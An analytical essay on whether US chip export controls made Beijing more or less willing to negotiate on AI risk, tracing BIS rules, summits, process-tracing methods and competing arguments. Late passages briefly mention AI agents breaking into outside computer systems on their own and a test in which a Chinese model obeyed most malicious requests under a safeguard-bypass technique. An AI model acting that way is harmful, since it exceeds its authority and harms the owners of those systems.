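# Whether US Chip Controls Made Beijing More or Less Willing to Negotiate on AI Risk

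## The chip controls and the talks on AI risk

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Exporters need a licence to send China these chips or the machines that make them, and the US government usually refuses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these chip controls. While tightening them, Washington also asked Beijing to discuss the dangers of AI. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva for these talks in May 2024. Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

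Views differ on whether the chip controls made Beijing more or less willing to negotiate on AI risk. One view is that a China short of chips has more reason to bargain. The opposite view is that a government losing access to a technology will not trust its rival's proposals for making that technology safe. Beijing may also decide about the talks for reasons that have little to do with chips.

### Why large AI models need advanced chips

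A large AI model consists of billions of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by running huge amounts of text or other data through it and repeatedly making small adjustments to the weights. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, which thousands of processors can do at the same time. Answering users after training, called inference, takes more of the same arithmetic. The best chips for this work are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and its competitors first developed to draw images on screens.

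Chip speed matters because large training runs require so many operations. In January 2025, BIS set a regulatory threshold at training runs of 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, would need about 3,000 years to complete a run of that size, while a hundred thousand such chips running continuously would need about twelve days. A developer with slower chips can in principle buy more of them, but then pays more for electricity and has to link more machines together.

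When AI chips pause, it is usually because of memory. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains in *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* that a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars sits idle if data reaches the processor too slowly. Makers of AI chips therefore mount high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast and expensive kind, right beside the processor. An industry analyst cited by CSIS estimates that HBM makes up roughly half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the supply.

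### How a chip control works

BIS keeps a list of goods, defined by technical parameters, that need a licence for certain destinations. In October 2022 it added entries for chips above a set level of performance and for computers that contain them. Chips below that threshold can go to China without this licence. For chips above it, BIS reviews applications under a "presumption of denial", which means that officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve. As CSIS points out, the "ban" on selling these chips is legally a licence requirement combined with a policy of refusal. The government can therefore loosen a control by changing how it treats applications, as the Trump administration later did with Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips.

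Some controls depend on the buyer or the use. The Entity List names companies and institutions that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers a risk to US security or foreign policy, and suppliers need a licence to deal with them. BIS also requires a licence for many goods when the exporter knows that they will end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Its rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops (10^17 operations a second) of double-precision computing power within 41,600 cubic feet.

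Most advanced chips come out of factories in Asia, so a law that covered only shipments from American ports would miss them. The foreign direct product rule deals with this. Under the version for AI chips, a foreign-made chip needs a US licence on three conditions:

- The chip meets the performance threshold.
- It is the product of certain US technology or software, or of a plant whose main equipment is.
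- The seller knows that the chip, or a device with the chip inside, is going to China.

The second condition is easy to meet because chip factories around the world use American equipment. The first Trump administration had already used this reasoning in 2020 to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips designed by the Chinese company Huawei.

China could get around these controls by making its own chips, so BIS also controls chipmaking tools. CSIS describes two tiers. Tools that are useful only for advanced chips need a licence for any customer in China. A much longer list of tools can make both older and advanced chips, and whether these need a licence depends on the factory that will use them. Under the limits BIS set in 2022, the requirement covers factories that make processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer, working memory (DRAM) of 18 nanometres or less,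 or storage memory (NAND) of 128 layers or more. Americans also need a licence to help such a factory, even if they ship nothing.

The controls restrict less in practice than on paper. According to CSIS, BIS has a few hundred employees to monitor trillions of dollars of exports. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, among others, obtained American equipment through shell companies and partner firms. Any pressure the controls put on Beijing is therefore smaller than their text suggests, and hard to measure from outside.

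### The four Biden-era rounds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the original package on 7 October 2022, and it took effect in stages over two weeks. It contained the chip threshold, the supercomputer control, the limits on chip factories and the restriction on American staff. It also extended the licence requirement for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List to cover foreign-made goods. These organisations included national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii. In the release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials justified the package on military and human-rights grounds, saying that China was using these chips to build advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to watch its own citizens.

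A less noticed part of the package did aim to change how Beijing behaves. BIS sends inspectors to check that foreign buyers are who they claim to be, and it needs the Chinese government's cooperation to do this in China. BIS announced that if a government held up a check for 60 days, BIS would put the buyer on a warning list, and that a further 60-day process could then move the buyer to the Entity List. This threat pressed Beijing to allow inspections, but BIS made no comparable demand about AI safety.

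In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its 2022 chip controls. The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it both calculated fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips, and Nvidia had since sold China versions with slower links. BIS dropped the test of link speed, kept the performance threshold, and added a limit on "performance density", or computing power relative to chip area, so that sellers could not get round the rule with many smaller chips. For chips just under the line, exporters now had to notify the government, which would decide within 25 days whether the sale needed a licence. Companies headquartered in China also needed a licence for controlled chips wherever they took delivery. BIS said in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) that the changes were meant to "close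 loopholes" and keep the 2022 controls effective against China's military modernisation.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said updates to the chip controls would probably come "at least annually", according to the law firm Skadden's *BIS Updates October 2022 Semiconductor Export Control Rules* (2023). Chinese officials at the Geneva talks seven months later could therefore expect the controls to tighten again, whatever the outcome of the talks.

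Earlier rounds of controls had barely restricted HBM, and Chinese companies had bought large quantities of it, Huawei mostly from Samsung. On 2 December 2024 BIS required a licence to export advanced HBM anywhere in China. It also added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List. It extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign-made chipmaking tools that contain even one chip made with US equipment. CSIS thinks this could conceivably cover every chipmaking tool in the world, including one that a Chinese firm builds from Chinese chips. CSIS adds that the US government did not expect Chinese firms in China to comply. The rule was aimed at American and allied companies, which have more to lose, and BIS exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that have equivalent controls.

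The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) contains the bluntest statement of purpose in the series. BIS said its two main objectives were to slow China's development of advanced AI "that has the potential to change the future of warfare" and to impair China's effort to build its own chip industry.

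In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued two further rules. The larger one, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), extended licensing to most of the world. Close allies kept free access. Other countries could buy up to a national allocation, after which BIS would refuse applications. For the first time, BIS also controlled the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, starting with those that took 10^26 operations or more to train. Little changed for China itself, since the presumption of denial on chips was already in place. The aim was to keep the largest training centres in the United States and allied countries, and to stop China from getting chips through third countries.

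Two days later BIS required manufacturers that make chips designed by other companies to investigate more carefully. It suspected some designers of misstating how powerful their chips were so that a manufacturer would accept the order, as the law firm WilmerHale explained in *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025).

The worldwide licensing scheme never came into force. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would withdraw the scheme and would not enforce it in the meantime. It objected that the scheme burdened American firms and offended friendly countries. On the same day it warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's AI chips, so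 the withdrawal was not a gesture towards Beijing.

BIS did not present the controls as a way to bring Beijing into talks about AI risk in any of the four main releases, but their stated aim changed. In 2022 BIS wanted to limit Chinese AI "for uses that are contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". By December 2024 it wanted to slow advanced AI in China and hold back the Chinese chip industry, arguing that both would serve the military. CSIS sees less of a shift. In its analysis, the controls had served since 2022 to cut China off from the future of AI and prevent it from making substitutes, while protecting American sales of less advanced products. If CSIS is right, the official language changed to match a policy that already existed. Either way, people in Beijing can easily cite the December wording as evidence of containment, the Chinese government's word for an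 effort to hold back the country's development.

### "Small yard, high fence"

The Biden administration called its policy a "small yard and high fence", meaning that it would strictly protect a set of technologies that it promised to keep small. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made the phrase famous in an April 2023 speech at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), was mainly a defence of government investment in American industry. The phrase was meant to reassure listeners that most trade with China would continue.

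Critics attacked the "small yard, high fence" policy from both directions. Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative policy group, wrote in a collection of reactions from Brookings that narrow limits were not enough and that the two economies should separate. The Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS, 2024), a Washington think tank critical of the controls, forecast in a May 2024 newsletter that by the end of the year the yard would be "a lot wider" and the fence "a lot taller". The December 2024 round of controls bore out this forecast, and the January 2025 framework went further. Xi also objected to the phrase. According to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), he told Biden at the Lima meeting that "small yard, high fences" was not what a major country should pursue.

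Han's *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, in the *South China Morning Post*, reported that on the eve of the Geneva meeting a senior US official told reporters that technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation". The official said the United States was open to a channel for discussing the issues. This position ruled out linkage, in which agreement on one issue depends on concessions on another. Governments often use sanctions this way, offering to lift them in return for something. The Biden administration made no such offer on chips, so if its controls made Beijing more willing to talk about AI risk, they must have done so in some other way.

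### What the AI risk talks are, and who conducts them

AI risk talks are official exchanges between the US and Chinese governments on the dangers of AI: misuse by criminals or terrorists, accidents, systems that escape human control, and military use. They grew out of a meeting between Biden and Xi at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) described the Geneva session as an exchange of views on how each government understands and tries to address the risks of advanced AI. US officials expected no joint statement and excluded any cooperation on research. ICAS reported that Beijing wanted a larger role for the United Nations and equal access to AI technology for all countries. Equal access is hard to reconcile with refusing export licences for chips, so Beijing's agenda could bring the chip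 dispute into the talks even though Washington had declared the subject closed.

Both delegations included institutions with a direct stake in the chip controls. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation, which also included officials from the Commerce Department, which houses BIS. China sent officials from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state economic planning agency, which helps steer the industrial policy that BIS was trying to slow.

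## What would show that pressure changed Beijing's willingness

China's economic planners, who had a grievance over the chip controls, attended the Geneva talks. Several explanations fit their presence. The shortage of chips may have made Beijing more willing to talk. The planners may have come to make sure the Chinese side conceded nothing to a government that was withholding chips. Or the Foreign Ministry may have invited every body that deals with AI, as it would have without the controls. Choosing between these explanations requires a measure of Beijing's willingness and a way to judge which explanation each piece of evidence favours.

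### Five steps of willingness

Outsiders cannot observe how willing the Chinese leadership is, but they can observe much of what its officials do. Five steps, in rough order of what they cost Beijing, make up a scale:

1. Beijing attends. Its officials come to a meeting that has AI risk on the agenda.
2. Beijing discusses risks and not only grievances. Its officials talk about misuse, accidents or loss of control as well as about chips, and a participant or a readout (a government's own published summary of a meeting) confirms it.
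3. Beijing accepts a stated norm. It puts its name to a sentence about how governments should use AI.
4. Beijing agrees to a standing channel. Named officials on both sides have a duty to meet or to answer, even when relations are bad.
5. Beijing accepts a limit that others can check. It might agree, for instance, to keep AI out of some military task and let the other side see enough to know whether it complied.

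The third step is hard to establish because two governments can describe the same conversation differently. After President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That is a general aim and includes no rule about military operations, so the Shenzhen meeting counts as the third step only if Bessent's account of what Xi accepted is correct.

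The fourth step can also be partly completed. In September 2026 China's Foreign Ministry announced a regular dialogue with Washington on AI and a channel for incidents, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. Beijing has agreed to have the channel but not yet to how it works. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and probably assign technical staff.

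Beijing does not have to take the steps in order. It accepted the Lima norm on nuclear weapons although the Geneva talks had produced no second round. Every step above the first also needs Washington's agreement, so the scale does not measure Beijing alone. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). If the two governments never reach the fifth step, Washington may be the reason. What Beijing offers and refuses in negotiations is better evidence of its willingness than what the two sides sign, though it is harder to find out.

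### Three claims and what to expect from each

The pressure claim is that chip controls make Beijing more willing to negotiate on AI risk, and the hardening claim is that they make it less willing. The separation claim is that Beijing makes decisions about AI risk talks largely independently of the controls.

All three concern the net effect, because controls can make some officials more willing to negotiate and others less. A new round might push China's economic planners towards talks while convincing the security services that American safety proposals are a trap. Evidence of one reaction therefore doesn't show which reaction determined Beijing's position.

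| | If the pressure claim is true | If the hardening claim is true | If the separation claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Beijing moves up the scale after a tightening and loses interest after a loosening | Beijing cancels, delays or sends junior officials after a tightening, and moves up after a loosening | Beijing's steps have no regular relation to the controls and follow something else, such as the summit calendar |
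| Agenda | Beijing offers something on AI risk and asks for chips in return | Beijing refuses to discuss risk until Washington gives way on chips | Beijing raises both subjects and makes neither depend on the other |
| Official wording | Officials adopt more of the American language on risk after a tightening | Officials describe the safety proposals themselves as containment | The language on AI risk stays much the same through tightenings and loosenings |
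| Private accounts | Officials name the chip shortage as a reason to engage | Officials say that they could not trust proposals from a government that was cutting off their chips | Officials explain their decisions with little or no mention of chips |

People who hold the pressure claim expect different agendas. If China feared falling behind, it might ask for limits on the most advanced American models instead of asking for chips, and this would fit the claim just as well.

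Official wording is the easiest of the four kinds of evidence to collect, but it can mislead. Before Geneva in May 2024, Beijing wanted a larger role for the United Nations in governing AI. On 28 September 2026, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun again called for the UN to have a central role, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported. Beijing's position on the UN had not changed, though Washington had both tightened and loosened the chip controls in between. That fits the separation claim a little better than its rivals, but it is weak evidence because foreign ministries repeat stock phrases for years whatever their governments are thinking.

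### Process tracing

Political scientists study such problems with process tracing. The researcher takes a single case, works out which intermediate events each explanation requires, and checks whether they happened. Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, compares this to a doctor's diagnosis or a detective's investigation. The method suits this question because nobody can run experiments on summits, and the meetings at which the two governments could have discussed AI risk are too few for statistical analysis.

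Some evidence can settle far more than other evidence, and Van Evera (2016), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, judges it on two properties. Certitude is how sure one can be that the evidence will turn up if the explanation is true, and uniqueness is how hard it would be to account for the evidence in any other way.

A hoop test has high certitude and low uniqueness, so failing it seriously weakens an explanation, while passing it only keeps the explanation possible. Van Evera's example is whether the accused was in the state on the day of the murder. For the pressure claim, one hoop test is whether Beijing agreed to hold AI risk talks after the first controls in October 2022. If Chinese officials had agreed to such talks before then, the controls could not have caused that agreement. Passing this test proves very little, because everything else Beijing has done since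 that date also came after the first controls.

A smoking-gun test has high uniqueness and low certitude. If a historian found an internal Chinese paper, written shortly before the Geneva talks, that advised the leadership to attend because the chip shortage had weakened China's position, it would strongly support the pressure claim. Not finding one would barely weaken the claim, since Beijing seldom releases internal advice. Van Evera describes a similar dispute about the Spanish–American War of 1898. Some historians blame a conspiracy of American leaders who wanted the Philippines, and others reply that the leaders' diaries and letters contain no trace of one. The underlying disagreement is about whether conspirators would have left a trace.

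Van Evera calls evidence that scores low on both properties a "straw in the wind". A Chinese complaint about chips at the start of a meeting is one example. Evidence that scores high on both is "doubly decisive". A full and authentic record of the discussion in which China's leaders decided to send a delegation to Geneva would qualify, but Van Evera notes that such evidence is rare.

Bennett and another political scientist, David Collier, had earlier sorted the four tests by whether passing them was necessary or sufficient to establish an explanation, but in 2014 Bennett withdrew that wording as too categorical. Another explanation may fit the evidence better, some evidence is always unavailable, and researchers misread what they have. Even the imagined Chinese paper could mislead, because its writer might have favoured the talks for some other reason and mentioned chips to appeal to the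 reader.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Bennett replaces "necessary" and "sufficient" with Bayes' theorem, a rule for changing a probability when new evidence arrives. The researcher needs three numbers: how likely the explanation seemed beforehand, how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true, and how likely it would be if the explanation were false. In Bennett's illustration, an explanation starts at 40 per cent, and the evidence has a 20 per cent chance of turning up if the explanation is true and a 5 per cent chance if it is false. Finding the evidence raises the explanation's probability to 73 per cent, while failing to find it lowers the probability only to 36 per cent. The effect of finding the evidence depends on the ratio between the two chances, here four to one, and a ratio of one to one would leave the probability unchanged.

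The researcher needs to ask how likely the evidence would be under each of the three claims. Fairfield and Charman (2015), in *Formal Bayesian process tracing*, advise against testing an explanation only against the statement that it is false. Their example is guessing whether the next person one meets will have red hair. Starting at fifty-fifty makes no sense, because "not red" covers brown, black, blonde, grey and white. Similarly, "the pressure claim is false" covers both hardening and separation. When there is no reason to prefer any of the rival explanations, they start them all at the same probability.

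For any one of the claims, the rule is:

P(claim | evidence) = P(claim) × P(evidence | claim) ÷ the sum of the same product for all three claims

All the numbers in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Invented numbers | Pressure | Hardening | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance that Beijing attends and complains about chips, if the claim is true | 60% | 50% | 55% |
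| Probability after Beijing attends and complains | 36% | 30% | 33% |
| Chance of finding an internal paper that advises attending because of the chip shortage, if the claim is true | 10% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Probability after someone finds the paper | 87% | 4% | 9% |
| Probability after a search finds no paper | 31% | 34% | 34% |

The last two rows start again from equal probabilities for all three claims, so the starting probabilities cancel out. The first result for the pressure claim is therefore 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.50 + 0.55), or 36 per cent.

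China's attendance and complaints do little to show which claim is true, because a Chinese delegation would probably complain about chips under any of them. It would complain whether it wanted relief or had come to refuse everything, and a delegation that had come for unrelated reasons would still have instructions to raise the subject. The paper is much stronger evidence, because hardly anyone would write it unless the shortage was a reason to attend. It is ten times more likely under the pressure claim than under the separation claim, and twenty times more likely than under the hardening claim.

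A critic could reject the 50 per cent figure and insist that a hardened Beijing would stay at home. If the hardening claim implies only a 10 per cent chance that Beijing attends and complains, the probabilities after the same observation are 48 per cent for pressure, 8 for hardening and 44 for separation. Attendance then counts heavily against hardening but still does not distinguish pressure from separation. The remaining disagreement is whether a hardened Beijing boycotts talks or attends and concedes nothing. Fairfield and Charman see narrowing disagreements in this way as one of the main uses of writing the numbers down. They also warn that putting numbers on qualitative evidence is quite arbitrary, which is a reason not to take the percentages themselves seriously.

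Weak evidence can add up. Bennett compares it to a coin that keeps landing heads. Each toss means little, but a long run suggests that the coin is biased. This works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Chinese complaints about chips are not independent, because diplomats at different meetings often speak from the same approved text, so the tenth complaint adds almost nothing to the first.

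The same arithmetic can also show how strong the evidence must be to justify a given level of confidence. Bennett calculates that moving from 40 per cent to 95 per cent confidence in an explanation requires evidence about 28 times more likely if the explanation is true than if it is false. No public statement by the Chinese government about chips and AI risk is nearly that strong as evidence.

### Control rounds and diplomatic steps, 2022 to 2026

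The dates of US policy changes are weaker evidence of Beijing's willingness than internal papers would be. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* dates the first two rounds of controls, and Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported the worldwide licensing scheme on the day it came out. Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι*, a Greek account of the October 2025 trade truce, reports that Washington agreed to suspend for a year a rule extending export controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, published the January 2026 change that let some advanced chips go to China under conditions. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) covers the November 2026 rule on Chinese companies that rent computing power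 abroad.

The last column gives the number of days since the most recent change in the controls.

| Date | Chip controls | Diplomatic step | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First round | | |
| 14 November 2022 | | Biden and Xi meet in Bali | 38 |
| 17 October 2023 | Tightened | | |
| 15 November 2023 | | Biden and Xi meet at Woodside, which leads to the AI risk talks | 29 |
| 14 May 2024 | | Geneva talks on AI risk | 210 |
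| 16 November 2024 | | Lima statement on nuclear weapons | 396 |
| 2 December 2024 | Tightened | | |
| 13 January 2025 | Worldwide licensing scheme | | |
| 15 January 2025 | Stricter checks by chip manufacturers | | |
| 13 May 2025 | Worldwide scheme dropped | | |
| 29 September 2025 | Extended to subsidiaries | | |
| 30 October 2025 | Subsidiaries rule suspended | Trump and Xi agree on a trade truce in South Korea | 31 |
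| 15 January 2026 | Loosened for some chips | | |
| May 2026 | | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | about 120 |
| 25 September 2026 | | Trump and Xi agree in Washington on an AI dialogue and an incident channel | 253 |
| 16 November 2026 | Tightened | | |
| 19 November 2026 | | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | 3 |

The timing of diplomatic progress is weak evidence for either the pressure claim or the hardening claim. The Woodside summit came 29 days after the US tightened controls, which fits the pressure claim. The Lima norm came after more than a year without a major new round of controls, and the incident channel came eight months after a loosening, which both fit the hardening claim.

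Much of the closeness in time between the meetings and the chip controls comes from the calendar. Five of the eight meetings took place in October or November, around a yearly summit of the G20 or of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. BIS issued its 2022 and 2023 rounds in October, and Raimondo had promised updates at least once a year. Two yearly events that both fall in autumn will be close together even if neither affects the other.

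Meetings can also influence the controls. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reported that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology just before he meets Xi. It also linked the rule of 16 November 2026 to reports that the Commerce Department had ignored chip smuggling, in the week after a scandal forced out Nvidia's chief executive. Summits and American politics can therefore both affect when a round comes out, and a government may hold a rule back until a meeting is over. The December 2024 round came 16 days after Lima, so the Lima statement is much closer to that round than to the previous one. Beijing could have seen the December round coming and acted before BIS published it.

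The date of a rule also doesn't reliably show when a shortage began. Chinese companies stockpiled memory before BIS restricted it. The Korea Times reported that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the Commerce Department delayed a replacement for the worldwide scheme. The table also omits some decisions on individual products. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) reported that BIS tightened its limits on AI chips for China in April 2025. The administration later relaxed its treatment of Nvidia's H20. Matching Beijing's behaviour to the pressure it felt would require monthly data on how short of chips Chinese companies were, which a list of rules doesn't provide.

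There were also no AI risk talks before the chip controls to use as a comparison, because the talks began after October 2022. We can only compare periods of tighter and looser controls, and other things changed between those periods too. By September 2026, the two countries had a trade truce, and AI agents had broken into outside computer systems on their own. Either development could have made an incident channel more attractive to Beijing.

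Dates are more useful when they show what each side expected just before a new rule and what happened just after it. Six days before the rule of 16 November 2026, Bessent said in a speech that he expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue on AI. According to Business Standard, he expected exchanges on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, so the rule cannot have put human control on the agenda. After the meeting, Bessent reported agreement on human control over military decisions, which counts against any version of the hardening claim in which Beijing responds to tighter controls by immediately breaking off talks. The agreement does not show whether Xi had been ready to accept more before 16 November, which only someone on the Chinese side could say.

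## The case that an American lead brings Beijing to the table

Six months before Shenzhen, Bessent had given his own explanation of why the two governments were talking. On 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, he told the television channel CNBC that Washington could have "wholesome discussions" with China on AI "because we are in the lead", as Avcioglu reported in *US can hold AI talks with China* (2026). He doubted that the discussions would be the same if China were that far ahead. Others have turned this idea into a case for tighter chip controls, which runs as follows:

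1. Chip controls slow Chinese AI, so the American lead grows or at least lasts.
2. A government that is behind fears what the leader's systems can do and wants rules to restrain them.
3. The leader has less to fear and more to offer, so it can set the terms.
4. Chip controls therefore make Beijing more willing to negotiate.

### Three versions of the pressure claim

Chris McGuire, who handled US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, makes the fullest version of this case in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before the May summit. He starts from the view that Beijing is mostly unwilling to make or keep serious commitments on AI safety and sees safety talks mainly as a way to get American technology. He puts China eight months behind the United States, a gap he thinks Chinese leaders believe they can close. As long as they believe that, he argues,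 they will refuse any limit that would slow them down.

McGuire therefore recommends talks that deal only with safety and exclude export controls, combined with "maximum pressure" outside the talks. Washington would close the loopholes through which Chinese firms still buy American chips, rent them over the internet, smuggle them through third countries or make their own with American tools. He estimates this could stretch the lead to 18 or 24 months. Beijing would then see American AI as a grave danger and find even modest limits on it worth negotiating for. McGuire also expects Beijing to keep such an agreement, because it would fear that superior American models would expose any cheating.

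His claim that AI models double in capability every four months helps explain why he expects a longer lead to change Beijing's mind. At that rate, an eight-month lead would make American models four times as capable as Chinese ones, an 18-month lead about 23 times, and a 24-month lead 64 times. Capability has no agreed unit, so these numbers only illustrate the scale of the change he has in mind.

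This version is a forecast about tighter controls. McGuire thinks the existing ones have not made Beijing willing to negotiate. According to VOA, he told a panel after the September 2026 summit that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is still near enough to believe it can catch up. He says Beijing has long wanted dialogue, but he thinks only a larger lead can bring the fifth step on the scale, a limit that others can check.

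Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its version of the argument, *2028* (2026), on the day of Bessent's interview. *2028* describes two possible worlds in that year. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and in the other, Chinese models trail by only a few months. Anthropic says that the prospects for engaging China on safety are best when the United States has a large advantage, which also gives Washington leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade. It asks for tighter chip controls and for action against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially from both. *2028* says little about why Beijing would respond to leverage by negotiating instead of working harder to escape it.

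Bessent bases his argument on the American lead, but as the news site Domino Theory pointed out, he did not say what part the chip controls play in maintaining it. His government had loosened the controls in January, and when CNBC asked about reported sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese companies, he spoke only of "a lot of back and forth". He also compared an American lead with a Chinese one, which leaves open whether an 18-month American lead would achieve more than an eight-month one.

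His remark is weak evidence of Beijing's reasons in any case, because he was defending talks that some in Congress distrusted. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. A Treasury secretary facing that suspicion would say he was negotiating from strength whether or not the pressure claim was true. The Chinese announcement is no more revealing, because Guo Jiakun's statement that the dialogue would help AI serve human progress fits all three claims equally well.

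### Whose willingness a lead changes

People who argue from an American lead often merge two claims, that a lead makes Beijing willing to negotiate and that it makes Washington willing or American AI safer. Bessent's words to CNBC could mean either. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports a clearer statement of the first claim, in which he said that China was interested in discussing guardrails because of the American lead.

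Anthropic's main safety argument is at least as much about the American side as the Chinese. It says that if Chinese developers are close behind, companies in both countries will release models sooner and test them less, and both governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground. It also notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In that test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are a reason to want Chinese developers to take more care, but they do not show that a wider American lead would make them do so or move their government to negotiate.

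Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions even the narrower idea that a lead buys time for caution. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he says he is not convinced a large American lead would produce safer outcomes. He cites a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which teams race to build AI and can skimp on safety to go faster. When teams cannot see each other's strength, adding competitors raises the danger at low levels of capability and reduces it at higher ones. That result concerns the number of competitors rather than the gap between them, so it supports Ding only loosely.

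The Trump administration's behaviour counts against the idea that a lead makes Washington willing to negotiate. The United States was ahead throughout 2025, yet according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, the White House remained unenthusiastic about safety talks for most of the year before the May summit. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump resisted new guardrails in September 2026 because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

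Fudan University's account of the May talks is nearly the opposite of Bessent's. It says Washington had publicly treated China as an equal competitor for the first time, and so had to include it in American plans for keeping AI stable. If that is right, Washington negotiated because the gap was small, and a wider lead would remove one of its reasons to keep talking. A Chinese university has its own motive for describing China as an equal, but the American record since 2025 fits this account better than the idea that a country in the lead becomes generous.

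### How far the controls slowed China

The argument that pressure pushes Beijing to negotiate holds only if the controls have a large effect on Chinese AI. Estimates of that effect from 2026 differ widely because they measure different things.

| What is compared | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best American and best Chinese models, in time | China eight months behind | McGuire |
| The same | United States "at least several months" ahead | Anthropic |
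| The same, January 2026 | China "a matter of months" behind | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, cited by Fudan University |
| The same, by users' votes on the Arena website, March 2026 | United States 2.7 per cent ahead | Stanford University's AI Index, cited by Fudan University |
| AI computing power produced in 2026 | China makes about 2 per cent as much as US firms | McGuire |
| Huawei's output of computing power against Nvidia's | 4 per cent in 2026, 2 per cent in 2027 | An analysis cited by Anthropic |
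| Computing power available if Washington tightens access | United States has about 11 times as much | A study cited by Anthropic |
| Private investment in AI | United States about 23 times as much | Fudan University |

China is much further behind in making chips than in making models. Part of the reason is that Chinese firms also use American chips, which production figures leave out. Anthropic cites charges by US prosecutors that a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others diverted servers worth $2.5 billion to China. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips rented in data centres in Southeast Asia. BIS did not act against this kind of renting until its rule of 16 November 2026.

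Chinese developers also learn from American models. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Just Security reported. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* concludes that a narrow gap between Chinese and American models does not prove the controls failed, because Chinese progress depends partly on American models and distillation on this scale requires advanced chips.

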